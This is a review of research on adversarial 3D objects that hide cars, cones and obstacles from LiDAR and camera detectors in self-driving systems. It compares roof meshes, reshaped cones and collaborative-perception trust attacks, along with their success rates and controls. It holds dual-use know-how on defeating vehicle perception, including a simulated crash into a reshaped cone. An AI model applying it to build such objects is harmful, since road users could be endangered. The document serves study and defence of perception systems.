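A load on a car's roof keeps the same position relative to the car, so an attacker can optimise one mesh over thousands of cars and test it on thousands of others, whereas Xiao and colleagues fitted each rabbit to a single scene. Tu and colleagues also chose the roof because gravity holds the object in place, the object doesn't get in the way of traffic, and other vehicles are less likely to block the LiDAR's view of a roof than of a bonnet or a boot.

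### One mesh for thousands of cars

The researchers took the cars from KITTI, a dataset of LiDAR scans of real streets, and simulated the object on the roof in software. After they excluded cars with fewer than 10 laser points, 6,864 cars remained in the training set and 6,544 in the validation set.

To place the object, the program has to know where the roof is. KITTI provides a box around each car but no roof, and the scan covers only the parts of the car that face the sensor. Tu and colleagues therefore fit a complete car model to each scan:

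1. They describe every car in a library of 3D models by a *signed distance function* F, which gives the distance from any point in space to the car's surface and is zero on the surface itself. They then compress the library so that a few numbers are enough to describe a car's shape.
2. For each car in a scan, they adjust these numbers to minimise Σ F(p)² over the car's laser points p. The sum is zero if every point lies exactly on the surface of the model.
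3. They convert the fitted model into a mesh, treat its top 20 cm as the roof, and put the object at the roof's centre, turned to match the car's direction.

Any error in the fit affects the attack. For example, if the estimated roof is too high, the object hovers above the real roof, even though the optimisation allows no vertical shift.

In the ordinary version of PIXOR, each cell records only whether it contains a laser point. The mesh hid 77.3% of the cars that this version had detected without it. A mesh optimised separately for the density version hid 80.9%. This difference is too small to show that the density version is easier to fool, because two copies of the ordinary version differed by more. When the researchers retrained the ordinary version from a different random starting point, a mesh optimised for the new copy hid 72.1%.

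The control, an unshaped sphere of the same size, hardly lowers the density version's recall, so just having an object on the roof explains little of the 80.9%. The researchers show this control only for the density version, and only as a curve, without a success rate.

A later attempt to repeat the attack had much weaker results. Tu and colleagues had hidden 57.5% of cars from PointPillars and 32.3% from PointRCNN. When Cheng and colleagues ran the attack on the same detectors with its original settings, bird's-eye-view mAP fell by only 12.2% and 15.5%, respectively. A plain sphere already lowered mAP by 7.1% and 10.2%.

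The two teams measure success differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because PointPillars' mAP would have fallen by far more than 12.2% if the attack had hidden more than half of the cars. Cheng and colleagues also used different copies of the detectors, built their own tool for locating the roof, and optimised with gradients instead of the genetic algorithm that Tu and colleagues used. Any of these differences could have weakened the attack. So although the 77.3% and 80.9% figures are good evidence about two versions of one detector, they are a poor guide to LiDAR detectors in general.

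### Couches, canoes and chairs

The mesh grown from a sphere does not look like anything people carry on their cars. In a second test on the ordinary PIXOR, Tu and colleagues started from 3D models of six everyday objects and let each vertex move by at most 3 cm. A shape classifier still recognised the altered objects at least 92.3% of the time.

| Object on the roof | Cars hidden by the unaltered object | Cars hidden by the optimised object | Share of the remaining cars hidden by optimising |
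|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 59% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 45% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 42% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 36% |
| Bicycle | 19.6% | 32.4% | 16% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 11% |

The last column assumes that the optimised object hides every car that the unaltered one did. Under that assumption, how well the attack works depends heavily on the object. Chairs and bicycles consist largely of gaps, so fewer laser beams hit them and the attacker can alter fewer points. Size does not explain the difference, because the bicycle is as long as the couch and taller.

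Shape may not be responsible for the whole increase, because the optimisation could also turn the object freely and shift it by up to 10 cm. The couch is 1.69 metres long, so turning it by 10 degrees moves its ends by about 15 cm, while reshaping could move a vertex by at most 3 cm. PIXOR's output changes only when a point crosses into another cell. If the cells are 10 cm wide, a 3 cm shift along one axis moves only about three in ten points across a boundary. An unaltered couch in the optimised position would have been a better control, because the rise from 23.3% to 68.6% measures the combined effect of reshaping, turning and shifting.

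Without any optimisation, an ordinary object on the roof hid between 14% and 27% of the cars that PIXOR had found. Some of these cars may still have had a badly placed box, because Tu and colleagues measure success in the bird's-eye view at an IoU threshold of 0.7. Including the load can't have made the boxes too large, because all six objects fit within the outline of a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide.

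We can't infer from these percentages how often a self-driving car would miss a car with a canoe on it, because they come from one model of each object, one detector and single scans. A self-driving car following another car has many scans in which to detect it. The percentages are consistent with roof loads being rare in the training data, and retraining the detector with random objects on the roofs makes it much harder to fool.

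Harmless loads affect other detectors very differently. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on KITTI, a plain sphere lowered bird's-eye-view mAP by 10.2% for PointRCNN but by only 1.2% for Voxel R-CNN and 1.3% for SECOND. In scans from the CARLA simulator, however, the sphere lowered SECOND's mAP by 43.9%. A detector that works well despite a roof load may therefore fail when the scans differ from its training data.

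Objects that people carry can have a similar effect. *OBJVanish* (2025) describes a search for combinations of a person, a pose and an everyday object that LiDAR detectors miss, with examples from simulation and real scenes. The search selects from a pool of existing objects, so no one has to manufacture an unusual shape.

### When a camera sees the load too

A camera might find a car that the LiDAR detector misses. Researchers have tested this with roof objects on three detectors that combine the two sensors in different ways.

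Frustum-PointNet is a *cascaded* detector, meaning it uses the camera and LiDAR one after the other. In the version attacked, YOLOv3 draws boxes on the image that determine which LiDAR points the second stage examines. In *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) optimised the shape of a mesh on the car's roof against the LiDAR stage, then its colours against YOLOv3. For cars of moderate difficulty, bird's-eye-view average precision fell from 83.6% to 37.8% with the shape alone, 36.0% with the colours alone and 22.7% with both.

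Shape looks about as effective as colour in these figures, but they don't include a control object. In their second paper, Abdelfattah and colleagues added one, a plain grey sphere, which lowered average precision from 85.1% to 51.5%. The reshaped mesh lowered it to 37.8%, so about 70% of that fall came from having any object on the roof. This share is approximate because the team changed how it calculated average precision between the two papers, yet reported identical values for the reshaped mesh in both, so those values may come from the older calculation.

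EPNet and MMF are *fusion* detectors, which process the image and the laser points in parallel and combine the results inside the network. EPNet adds image information to the laser points at several stages. MMF projects image features into 3D space and merges them with LiDAR features. Abdelfattah and colleagues attacked EPNet in their second paper. Tu, Li and colleagues attacked MMF in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), testing on KITTI and on XENITH, a dataset with 77,818 vehicles from North American cities. Both teams optimised the shape and colours of a single object over a whole dataset.

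The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each object hid. The control is a grey sphere for the first two detectors and a mesh with random shape and colours for MMF.

| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet | MMF on KITTI | MMF on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.4% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Optimised against LiDAR only | 34.2% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Optimised against the camera only | 42.8% | 48.6% | 26.1% | 42.8% |
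| Optimised against both | 55.6% | 63.2% | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Most of the attack's effect on both fusion detectors comes through the camera. A mesh optimised against LiDAR alone hides hardly more cars than the control, and on XENITH attacking both sensors is barely more effective than attacking the camera alone.

Frustum-PointNet is more sensitive to the LiDAR attack, but most of its misses must be displaced boxes rather than missing ones, because its second stage always fits a box to the points it receives and recall stays high at low IoU thresholds. The researchers gave this stage the correct image boxes from the dataset when they tested the LiDAR attack, so YOLOv3 did not contribute to these misses. If the LiDAR and camera attacks were independent, together they would hide 1 − 0.658 × 0.572 = 62% of the cars. They actually hide 55.6%, which suggests that they partly hide the same cars.

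### What the camera results say about shape

A camera-only attack can change an object's shape as well as its colours. The camera-only attack on EPNet changes only the colours of a sphere whose shape is fixed. For MMF, Tu and colleagues run the camera-only attack by blocking the gradient from the LiDAR branch, but the gradient from the image still reaches the vertices, so it can change both shape and colour. The 26.1% and 42.8% therefore show which sensor carried the effect, but not how much of it colour would achieve alone.

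Against EPNet, shape seems to matter once the colours are also adversarial. Reshaping a grey sphere raises its success rate by less than half a percentage point, but changing both shape and colour, rather than colour alone, raises it from 48.6% to 63.2%. Abdelfattah and colleagues attribute this gain of nearly 15 points to the additional LiDAR attack.

Size is another possible explanation. The coloured sphere is 80 cm across, so it covers about 0.50 square metres when seen from behind. The object with a free shape can be up to 120 cm wide and 80 cm high, so it can cover up to 0.96 square metres, which may give the attacker more room for colours. Testing a coloured sphere stretched to the same size would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

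Changing only the shape of a mesh is a weak attack on the two fusion detectors, although it works well on some LiDAR detectors. On KITTI, Tu and colleagues' mesh hid 31.9% of cars from a detector that used only LiDAR, but 8.0% from MMF when they attacked only its LiDAR branch. On XENITH, the figures were 23.8% and 9.5%. The 2020 attack hid 32.3% of cars from PointRCNN, but changing the shape of a grey mesh hid only 5.9% from EPNet, which resembles PointRCNN.

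The camera also gives the attacker another input to manipulate. Tu and colleagues conclude that adding images makes detectors more vulnerable overall. Their XENITH results support this, since the full attack hid 43.2% of cars from MMF, while the LiDAR attack hid 23.8% from the LiDAR-only detector. On KITTI, the rates were nearly the same, at 32.8% and 31.9%.

The way MMF combines its sensors may add to the problem. MMF attaches image features to a laser point by looking up the pixel where that point would appear. A point far behind the car can fall on or next to a pixel that shows the roof object, and so receive the object's features. Tu and colleagues use this to explain why their mesh sometimes makes MMF report cars that aren't there, often far away. At least one false box appeared in 4.4% of attacks on KITTI and 11.8% on XENITH.

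A mesh that works on many scenes from one dataset may do much worse on another. The mesh optimised on KITTI hid 14.2% of cars on XENITH, and the one optimised on XENITH hid 12.6% on KITTI. Both rates are more than double those of the random meshes but less than half those the meshes achieved on their own datasets. The researchers suspect that differences in image resolution and hardware are partly responsible.

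*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar imbalance between cameras and radar. It tested eight ways of disturbing the image and three ways of disturbing the radar points on five fusion designs. Disturbing the image damaged object detection far more. The study does not use meshes, so it supports the general point about cameras but provides no evidence about shape.

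### Fusion can still fail through LiDAR alone

The protection a camera gave EPNet and MMF does not extend to every attack on the LiDAR data. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added laser points above cars in KITTI scans and left the images unchanged. They attacked MVX-Net, a fusion detector that attaches image features to laser points much as MMF does. The attack hid 39% of 100 randomly chosen cars with 20 added points and 99% with 200.

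This attacker has much more freedom than one who reshapes a mesh. The points have to lie on the sensor's beams, but they can be anywhere in a space 3.6 metres long, 3.6 metres wide and 1 metre high, and need not form a surface. The program optimises them separately for each car, stops as soon as the detector misses it, and can start again from new random positions if an attempt fails, whereas the roof meshes have to work on all cars without further adjustment. The 99% result shows that MVX-Net can fail while its camera image is intact, but there may be no single solid object that would produce the same points.

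### Near and distant cars

The same study tested 1,016 cars between 5 and 45 metres from the sensor and found that more distant cars were easier to hide. The researchers attribute this to nearby cars returning more laser points, which give the detector more evidence. The 2020 attack on PointRCNN also worked much better on distant cars.

The two patterns may have different causes. The number of laser points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a car that returns 1,600 points at 10 metres returns about 100 at 40 metres. If an attacker adds 100 points at each distance, they amount to a sixteenth of the car's own points at 10 metres but equal them at 40 metres. A mesh loses points at the same rate as the car, because the sensor scans both with the same beams. If it returns 200 points at 10 metres, it returns about 12 at 40 metres, which is an eighth of the car's own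 points at either distance.

PointRCNN proposes a box from every laser point, so a more plausible explanation for this detector is that a distant car gets fewer proposals. MVX-Net does not propose boxes this way, and the added points probably succeed at long range because they outweigh the car's own points.

Distance also affects the two versions of PIXOR differently. Nearby cars are the hardest to hide from the ordinary version but the easiest to hide from the density version, although the rest of the network is the same. Tu and colleagues suspect that this is due to the precision of the input. Many points fall into each cell close to the sensor, and only the density version detects small changes in their positions, which gives the attacker fine control.

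If an attack works only at long range, the detector may find the car as it gets closer, while there is still room to brake. The density version of PIXOR has the more dangerous weakness because it is most likely to miss the closest cars.

### Simulated objects and real ones

In the attacks on PIXOR, EPNet, MMF and Frustum-PointNet, software added the roof objects to real scans and photographs, and nobody built the objects. Yang, Ji and colleagues also added their points in software, and only assumed the laser transmitter that would produce them on a road.

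Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AE-Morpher*, tested how often objects of this kind still hide a car in a more realistic scan. They used the 2020 method to produce 200 objects that hid a car at 15 metres in the original digital test. They then attached the objects to a car in a driving simulator, which scanned them again. At 15 metres, 46.0% still hid the car from PointPillars and 58.0% from PointRCNN. At 16 metres, the figures were 34.5% and 44.5%.

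The researchers attribute this to laser beams being too far apart to capture small bumps reliably. Beams separated by 0.4 degrees are about 10 cm apart at 15 metres. If the sensor moves slightly, the beams hit other parts of the surface and return different points. Simplified versions of the objects did better, but even they worked best at 15 metres, the distance the researchers had designed them for. They hid the car from PointPillars in 84.0% of cases at that distance and 41.0% at 16 metres.

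Zhu and colleagues also built two such objects and tested them on real cars. In the first test, they placed one on the roof of a parked car and slowly moved a LiDAR towards it from about 12 metres away. PointPillars missed the car in 71.4% of the frames. When the roof held an ordinary piece of cardboard, PointPillars found the car every time. In the second test, they put the object on the boot lid of another car, and PointPillars missed the car in 80.8% of the frames taken from between 12 and 3 metres away.

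This is the best evidence that a load's shape can hide a real car, because the control rules out the mere presence of cardboard as the cause. But the tests used only one detector, short and slow approaches, and a 16-beam sensor, whereas KITTI's has 64 beams. As in the test by Cao and colleagues, successive frames are not independent trials.

Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed one of their optimised objects and put it on a small car in front of a real LiDAR. They report that the attack also worked in this physical test, but they give no success rate. They leave physical tests out of their formal protocol because of the cost and the lack of standard set-ups.

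Neither physical test involved a camera. Zhu and colleagues attacked Apollo's combined camera and LiDAR detection only in the simulator, where they added adversarial colours to one of their objects and the system missed the car in 75.6% of frames.

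## Hiding an object by reshaping the object itself

An attacker who reshapes the target object itself removes some of the evidence the detector uses, so a missed detection is not always a mistake. For example, if the attacker flattens a traffic cone into a disc, the detector is right not to report a cone.

An adversarial attack is usually defined as one that keeps distortion within a limit. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) sets this limit so that the attack does not considerably change or destroy the information in the signal. Attackers differ in how strictly they limit changes to a mesh, and a successful attack means less when the limit is loose.

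Whether a missed object counts as a mistake also depends on what the detector is supposed to find. A cone detector may reasonably ignore a badly crumpled cone. But a self-driving car has to avoid any solid object 75 cm across, so missing one is a mistake even after a large change of shape.

### A cube that Apollo misses

Cao and colleagues tested an attack, LiDAR-Adv, that reshapes a cube until Apollo 2.0 no longer reports an obstacle.

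Apollo's software divides the area around the car into vertical columns and computes eight numbers for each, including the number of laser points, their mean height and their greatest height. The neural network receives these numbers instead of the points themselves. Like the cells in the ordinary version of PIXOR, these numbers block the gradient.

The researchers therefore built a smooth approximation of these features. Their first version divides the space into small cells and spreads each point over the eight nearest ones, using the same weights as the density version of PIXOR. This gives a gradient, but the counts are inaccurate. For example, a point that is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 cell widths from the centre of its cell along the three axes adds 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 to that cell's count instead of 1. A mesh that fools a network given these counts may not fool the real Apollo.

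A second version replaces the distance |Δ| along each axis with a steep S-shaped curve. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, gives it for cells of width 1 as

d = ½ + ½ tanh(μ(|Δ| − ½))

The weight is again the product of the three values of 1 − d. Cao and colleagues chose μ = 20, which makes d almost 0 inside the cell and almost 1 outside, and gives the point in the example a weight above 0.999.

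This accuracy weakens the gradient. For a point 0.2 cell widths inside the boundary, the curve is about 75 times flatter than the straight line it replaces, so only points close to a boundary give the attacker a useful gradient. Cao and colleagues also describe an adjustable mixture of the two versions.

The experiments covered cubes of two sizes at 45 combinations of position and orientation. They also included the evolutionary search, which keeps the best 5 meshes in each round.

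| Attack | 50 cm cube missed | 75 cm cube missed |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, with gradients | 32 of 45 (71%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| Evolutionary search | 28 of 45 (62%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The white-box attack did better at both sizes, but differences of four and seven cases could be due to chance. Both attacks did worse on the larger cube, probably because it returns more laser points. The researchers do not report how often Apollo missed the original cubes at these 45 settings, so some of the misses may not be due to the change of shape.

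They then optimised a single shape for nine positions on a grid extending 50 cm in each direction. Apollo missed it at all nine, which shows that the stand-in was accurate enough for the attack to work on the real software. The shape also worked at 96 of 100 new positions up to 50 cm away and at 91 of 100 between 50 cm and 1 metre away. These are good results for new positions, but a car at 50 km/h covers a metre in less than a tenth of a second.

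The road test, in which Apollo missed the printed object in all 36 frames, covered more varied views because the car drove past the object. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* reports a similar test with more frames and a better control. The researchers drove around a printed 75 cm cube, and the LiDAR detector from Apollo 2.5 found it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. The two tests used similar objects and the same model of sensor, and they shared some researchers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

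The cube still appears in the laser scan when Apollo fails to detect it. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) points out that a hidden object still blocks laser beams and leaves an empty area behind it.

### One shape for two sensors

Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, use both cameras and LiDAR, so in principle one sensor can detect an obstacle that the other misses. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* presents MSF-ADV, an attack on this combination that changes only the shape of an object in the road.

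Moving a vertex changes both the laser points and the shading in the camera image, so one shape can affect both sensors. The attacker renders the mesh for each sensor from that sensor's position and adds the two detectors' confidence scores. The attacker then searches for vertex positions that lower both scores.

Apollo and Autoware run their LiDAR and camera detectors separately and combine the outputs with fixed rules. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, since no rule can then recover it. They tested a traffic cone 1 metre high, a bench and a child's toy car, each in 100 scenes from KITTI. The object stood 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h. They used two LiDAR detectors, from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5, and two camera detectors, Apollo 5.5's and YOLOv3. The attack hid the cone and the bench in all 100 scenes with every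 pair of detectors they tried. For the toy car, the success rate was between 91% and 97%.

YOLOv3 must therefore have missed the reshaped bench in all 100 images, although its colour had not changed. This gives much broader evidence that shape can fool a camera detector than the three rabbit scenes do. However, the way the researchers chose scenes weakens this evidence. They used scenes in which the system detected the original object, and in their tests of defences an object counts as detected if at least one sensor detects it. If they used the same rule here, one detector may already have missed the original object in some scenes, and the attack would have had to fool only the other detector in those scenes.

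They also optimised a new shape for each scene, whereas a roof mesh has to work on thousands of cars. In another test, they varied the cone's position during optimisation and measured success at random distances between 5 and 35 metres. The success rate was about 96%, compared with about 80% when they optimised for a fixed position. The cone was always within 10 cm of the middle of the lane.

### A cone that is still a cone

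The 2021 attack has a strict limit on change. No vertex may move more than a set distance along any axis:

| Largest movement along each axis | Scenes in which both detectors missed the cone |
|---|---|
| 2 cm | 100% |
| 1 cm | 93% |
| 0.5 cm | 76% |

A metre-high cone with dents of 1 or 2 cm is still a traffic cone, so failing to detect it is a real mistake. The 105 people in a survey found the reshaped cone about as innocent as the original and less suspicious than some ordinary broken cones.

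A vertex that moves the maximum 2 cm along all three axes travels 3.5 cm, and the average vertex on the cone travelled about 3.3 cm, so the attack must have moved most vertices to or near the limit. This fits the lower success rates under tighter limits and suggests that a larger object or a more robust detector would require more visible changes.

The researchers also tested a mesh with random changes of about the same size, a control that most studies of reshaped meshes lack. They moved the cone's vertices at random by 3.35 cm on average, and both detectors missed it in only 8 of 100 scenes. Some vertices moved as far as 10 cm, so the random changes were, if anything, larger than the optimised ones. The optimised cone is therefore hidden by its particular shape, since random changes of this size rarely hide it.

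A genetic algorithm with the 2 cm limit succeeded in only 9 scenes. It tried only 2,000 cones per scene and might have done much better if it had tried more. Tu and colleagues' genetic algorithm did about as well as a gradient-based method, but it could run the detector far more times and worked on a mesh with few vertices.

### Printed cones and simulated crashes

Such objects are hard to test in the real world because of their size. The survey *Navigating Threats* gives 45 × 45 × 41 cm as the largest object 3D printers can make. Larger printers exist, but a metre-high cone needs an industrial one. The 2021 team had also lost access to its test vehicle, so it printed cones at 1:6.67 scale, about 15 cm high, and stood them on a paper road in front of a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR. The team then used software to scale the laser points up to real size.

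At 20 random positions, the detectors from Apollo 5.5 found the ordinary cone 19 times and the reshaped one twice. With the LiDAR detector from Apollo 2.5, for which the team had not optimised the cone, the counts were 16 and 3. This is the only test in which a camera and a LiDAR both recorded a printed version of the object. It shows that the effect on the camera can persist when the object is printed, at least in a laboratory. All 20 positions were in a square 6 cm wide. On a real road, this is equivalent to a square 40 cm wide and little more than 3 metres from the car, so the test covers a very small range of views.

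The team also put a reshaped cone into LGSVL, a driving simulator, and had Apollo 5.0 drive towards it at 30 km/h. The car hit the reshaped cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. According to the log, both detectors missed the reshaped cone in every frame, so Apollo had no detections of it to track over time. The 100 runs repeat a single situation with slight variations in timing and path, so they show that a miss can persist until the car crashes, but not how often this would happen on other roads.

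These results look different from those for roof objects, where shape alone had little effect on the fusion detectors EPNet and MMF. One reason may be that a roof object leaves the car's own laser points and pixels intact, while a reshaped cone is altered all over. Another may be that EPNet and MMF combine the sensor data inside the network rather than by fixed rules. The 2021 team did not test its cones on detectors of that type, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

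### How much the outline contributes

A reshaped cone differs from the original in both shading and outline, and the experiments do not separate the two. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, studied the outline alone. They pasted a flat white shape onto a person in a photograph and optimised only its contour, so that YOLOv3 would miss the person. They describe the contour as a *Fourier series*, a sum of circular motions of different speeds:

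F(t) = Σ cₖ eⁱᵏᵗ, for k from −K to K

As t runs from 0 to 2π, the point F(t) travels once around the outline. The terms with k = 1 and k = −1 give an ellipse, and those with larger |k| add finer bulges and notches. With K = 10, the attacker adjusts 42 numbers.

In the main example, the optimised shape reduced YOLOv3's confidence in the person to 15.9%. A white rectangle, ellipse, triangle and star of similar area left it between 93.2% and 94.9%. On 140 photographs, the attack's success increased with K, and it also worked on the detectors RetinaNet and FCOS.

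The comparison with plain shapes rules out the white colour and the covered area as explanations, but not which parts of the person the shape covers. An irregular shape may cover the head or shoulders where an ellipse of the same area does not. Turning the optimised shape upside down would have been a useful further control, because it keeps the contour but changes which parts of the person are hidden.

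The shape has no depth, so it has no shading and does not change with the viewpoint. It covers the person without altering the person's own outline, so this is not a mesh attack. Wang and colleagues leave 3D surfaces to future work, but their result suggests that the path of an edge can strongly affect a detector. If so, attackers who use a renderer that ignores how outlines move when the mesh changes may be losing much of the available effect.

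Recent attacks on camera-only detectors seem to make little use of reshaping. Li and colleagues describe a shift from altering textures and vertices towards camouflage, meaning optimised patches and paint for whole vehicles, though they also mention recent work that perturbs reconstructed meshes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also describes optimising the texture of a fixed mesh as a common strategy. It adds that detectors generally withstand tiny pixel changes better than classifiers do, which may discourage attacks that rely on subtle shading. The 2021 experiments with cones and benches therefore remain the main evidence that reshaping an object can hide it from a camera detector, though the same shape also had to fool a LiDAR detector.

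### Missed from behind, detected from the side

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, use a reshaped object to make a network of vehicles distrust an honest member. The vehicles share what their LiDARs detect. To protect the network from false reports, its software can reduce its trust in a vehicle that disagrees with the others. The attack, TrustFlip, uses an object that the honest vehicle fails to detect from behind while others detect it from the side, so the software attributes the disagreement to the honest vehicle.

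If c is the detector's confidence in the object, the attacker minimises −log(1 − c) to hide the object from behind and −log c to keep it detectable from other views. These aims conflict where the views share part of the surface, because moving a vertex to hide the object from one side often hides it from the other too. When the researchers optimised a box for both aims, the victim missed it in 73.2% of frames, but the other vehicles detected it in only 37.1%.

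They therefore chose three starting shapes that already achieve one of the aims. The first is an ordinary car whose mesh may change only at the rear, so that it still looks like a car from the side. The second is a car with a small flat part attached behind it. The third is a hollow structure made of two parallel boards. Laser beams from behind pass through it, while beams from the side hit it.

The table gives results on OPV2V, a simulated dataset with 430 short scenes. An object counts as detected if at least one other vehicle predicts a box that overlaps it, even if the box is displaced and the overlap is slight, and as missed if none does.

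| Object | PIXOR: missed by the victim | PIXOR: detected by others | PointPillars: missed by the victim | PointPillars: detected by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 20.0% | 71.9% | 9.2% | 74.6% |
| Plain box of similar size | 81.9% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 41.1% |
| Car altered at the rear | 88.5% | 51.5% | 90.8% | 61.4% |
| Car with attached part | 89.6% | 51.6% | 27.7% | 67.2% |
| Hollow structure | 84.7% | 54.9% | 60.6% | 64.0% |

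From behind, PIXOR misses a plain box almost as often as it misses any of the optimised objects. Its high miss rates are therefore weak evidence that optimising the shape helps hide an object, since PIXOR seems to miss most things that don't look like a car. The difference between the two views is better evidence, because other vehicles detect the optimised objects more than twice as often as the box.

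The strongest result is for the altered car on PointPillars, whose miss rate rises from 9.2% to 90.8%. But the limit on change is looser here than for the 2021 cone. It restricts which vertices may move and how large the mesh may get, but not how far each vertex may move. The main results also lack the right control, a car with random changes of the same size at the rear.

The attached part's effect also varies widely between detectors, with miss rates of 89.6% for PIXOR and 27.7% for PointPillars. *OBJVanish* reports a similar problem in CARLA simulations, where varying the attributes of a single object did not produce an attack that worked across LiDAR detectors.

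The effect on trust varies just as much. With the PointPillars detector, MATE, a defence that updates its estimate of each vehicle's trustworthiness over ten frames, wrongly classed the victim as untrustworthy in 87.8% of scenes with the altered car and 12.9% with an ordinary car. On V2X-Real, which consists of real scans to which the researchers added simulated laser points, the figures were 55.2% with the altered car and 27.8% with an ordinary one.

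Average precision over the full OPV2V dataset fell most, by 6.0 points, with another defence, LUCIA. But LUCIA distrusted the victim in 32.9% of frames, barely more than the 31.7% without an attack, so most of the loss probably comes from the altered car being harder to detect rather than from misplaced distrust.

The physical tests cover less than the simulations. Liu, Wang and colleagues built full-size versions of the hollow structure and the attached part and scanned them on a closed road with everything stationary. PointPillars missed both from behind and detected both from the side, but the researchers give no success rates. These prototypes had the unoptimised starting shapes, so they support the choice of starting shape but do not test the reshaping. The optimised versions of all three objects exist only as 1:35 prints. A LiDAR scan of these prints produced roughly the expected pattern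 of points, with almost none from the hollow structure. The researchers report no detector results for the prints, so the car with the altered rear has evaded detection only in simulated or partly simulated scans.

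## Which detectors have been tested, and which defences help

Liu and colleagues' 2026 attack on shared perception uses the detectors PIXOR (2018) and PointPillars (2019). Many other tests of reshaped meshes use detectors from the same few years.

### Mostly older detectors

The table lists detectors that researchers have attacked by reshaping a mesh, and the year each detector appeared. It leaves out *SABER* and *AdvMTO* because their attacks also change colours, so their results do not isolate the effect of shape.

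| Detector | Input | Type | Study | Reshaped mesh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (2018) | Camera | One-stage | Xiao and colleagues, 2018 | Near the target | Five successful examples, no success rate |
| YOLOv3 (2018) and Apollo 5.5's camera detector (about 2020) | Camera, alongside a separate LiDAR detector | One-stage | *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, 2021 | Target itself | Both sensors missed the object in 91% to 100% of scenes |
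| Apollo 2.0 (2018) | LiDAR | Scores cells, then clusters them | Cao and colleagues, 2019 | Target itself | Missed a 50 cm cube at 71% of positions and a 75 cm cube at 51% |
| PIXOR (2018) | LiDAR | One-stage, grid of cells | Tu and colleagues, 2020 | On the roof | Hid 77.3% of cars |
| PointPillars (2019) | LiDAR | One-stage, vertical columns | Tu and colleagues, 2020 | On the roof | Hid 57.5% of cars |
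| PointRCNN (2019) | LiDAR | Two-stage, single points | Tu and colleagues, 2020 | On the roof | Hid 32.3% of cars |
| SECOND (2018) | LiDAR | One-stage, grid of cells | Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | On the roof | One mesh lowered mAP by 43.0% in simulation, a plain sphere by 43.9% |
| PV-RCNN (2020) | LiDAR | Two-stage, cells and points | Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | On the roof | One mesh lowered mAP by 2.3%, a plain sphere by 6.5% |
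| Frustum-PointNet (2018) | Camera, then LiDAR | Cascaded | Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2021 | On the roof | Hid 34.2% of cars, a plain sphere 24.4% |
| EPNet (2020) | Camera and LiDAR | Fusion | Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2021 | On the roof | Hid 5.9% of cars, a plain sphere 5.5% |
| MMF (2019) | Camera and LiDAR | Fusion | Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021 | On the roof | Hid 8.0% and 9.5% of cars on two datasets, random meshes 5.7% and 5.1% |
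| PointPillars (2019) | LiDAR | One-stage, vertical columns | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Target itself | Missed the altered car in 90.8% of frames, an ordinary car in 9.2% |
| AttFusion (2022) | LiDARs of several vehicles | Shared features | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Target itself | Missed the altered car in 34.7% of frames, an ordinary car in 7.5% |
| Where2comm (2022) | LiDARs of several vehicles | Shared features | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Target itself | Missed the altered car in 63.6% of frames, an ordinary car in 19.8% |

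The detectors cannot be ranked from these results, because the studies use different meshes and measure success differently. The two newest detectors, AttFusion and Where2comm, combine LiDAR data from several vehicles. In the versions tested, each vehicle processes its own scan with PointPillars, so much of the design dates from before 2022.

The camera detectors are even older. The table contains no recent YOLO version, no DETR variant and no open-vocabulary detector, which looks for any object a user names in words. In their survey *RenderBender*, Hull and colleagues call for research into attacks on newer image networks, including transformers, because these may have different weaknesses.

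Only tests with reshaped meshes can show whether newer detectors are easier to fool, but their designs suggest some guesses. DETR (2020) learns to output one box per object without non-maximum suppression, so an attacker may have fewer duplicate boxes to suppress. Its transformer layers also let distant parts of the image influence one another directly, which could help a reshaped mesh hide a nearby target. An open-vocabulary detector could be harder to fool if its user searches for "car", "van" and "vehicle" at once, because the attacker then has to suppress all three.

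### Transfer between LiDAR detectors

An attacker who does not know which detector a car uses can optimise a mesh on a different one and hope that it also works against the car's. Tu and colleagues tested this with their roof mesh. Each row of the table is for a mesh optimised on one detector, and the columns give the share of cars it hid from each detector.

| Optimised on | PointPillars | PointRCNN | PIXOR | PIXOR (density) |
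|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 57.5% | 28.4% | 54.9% | 38.4% |
| PointRCNN | 20.5% | 32.3% | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| PIXOR | 8.2% | 20.1% | 77.3% | 66.0% |
| PIXOR (density) | 7.7% | 20.0% | 66.4% | 80.9% |

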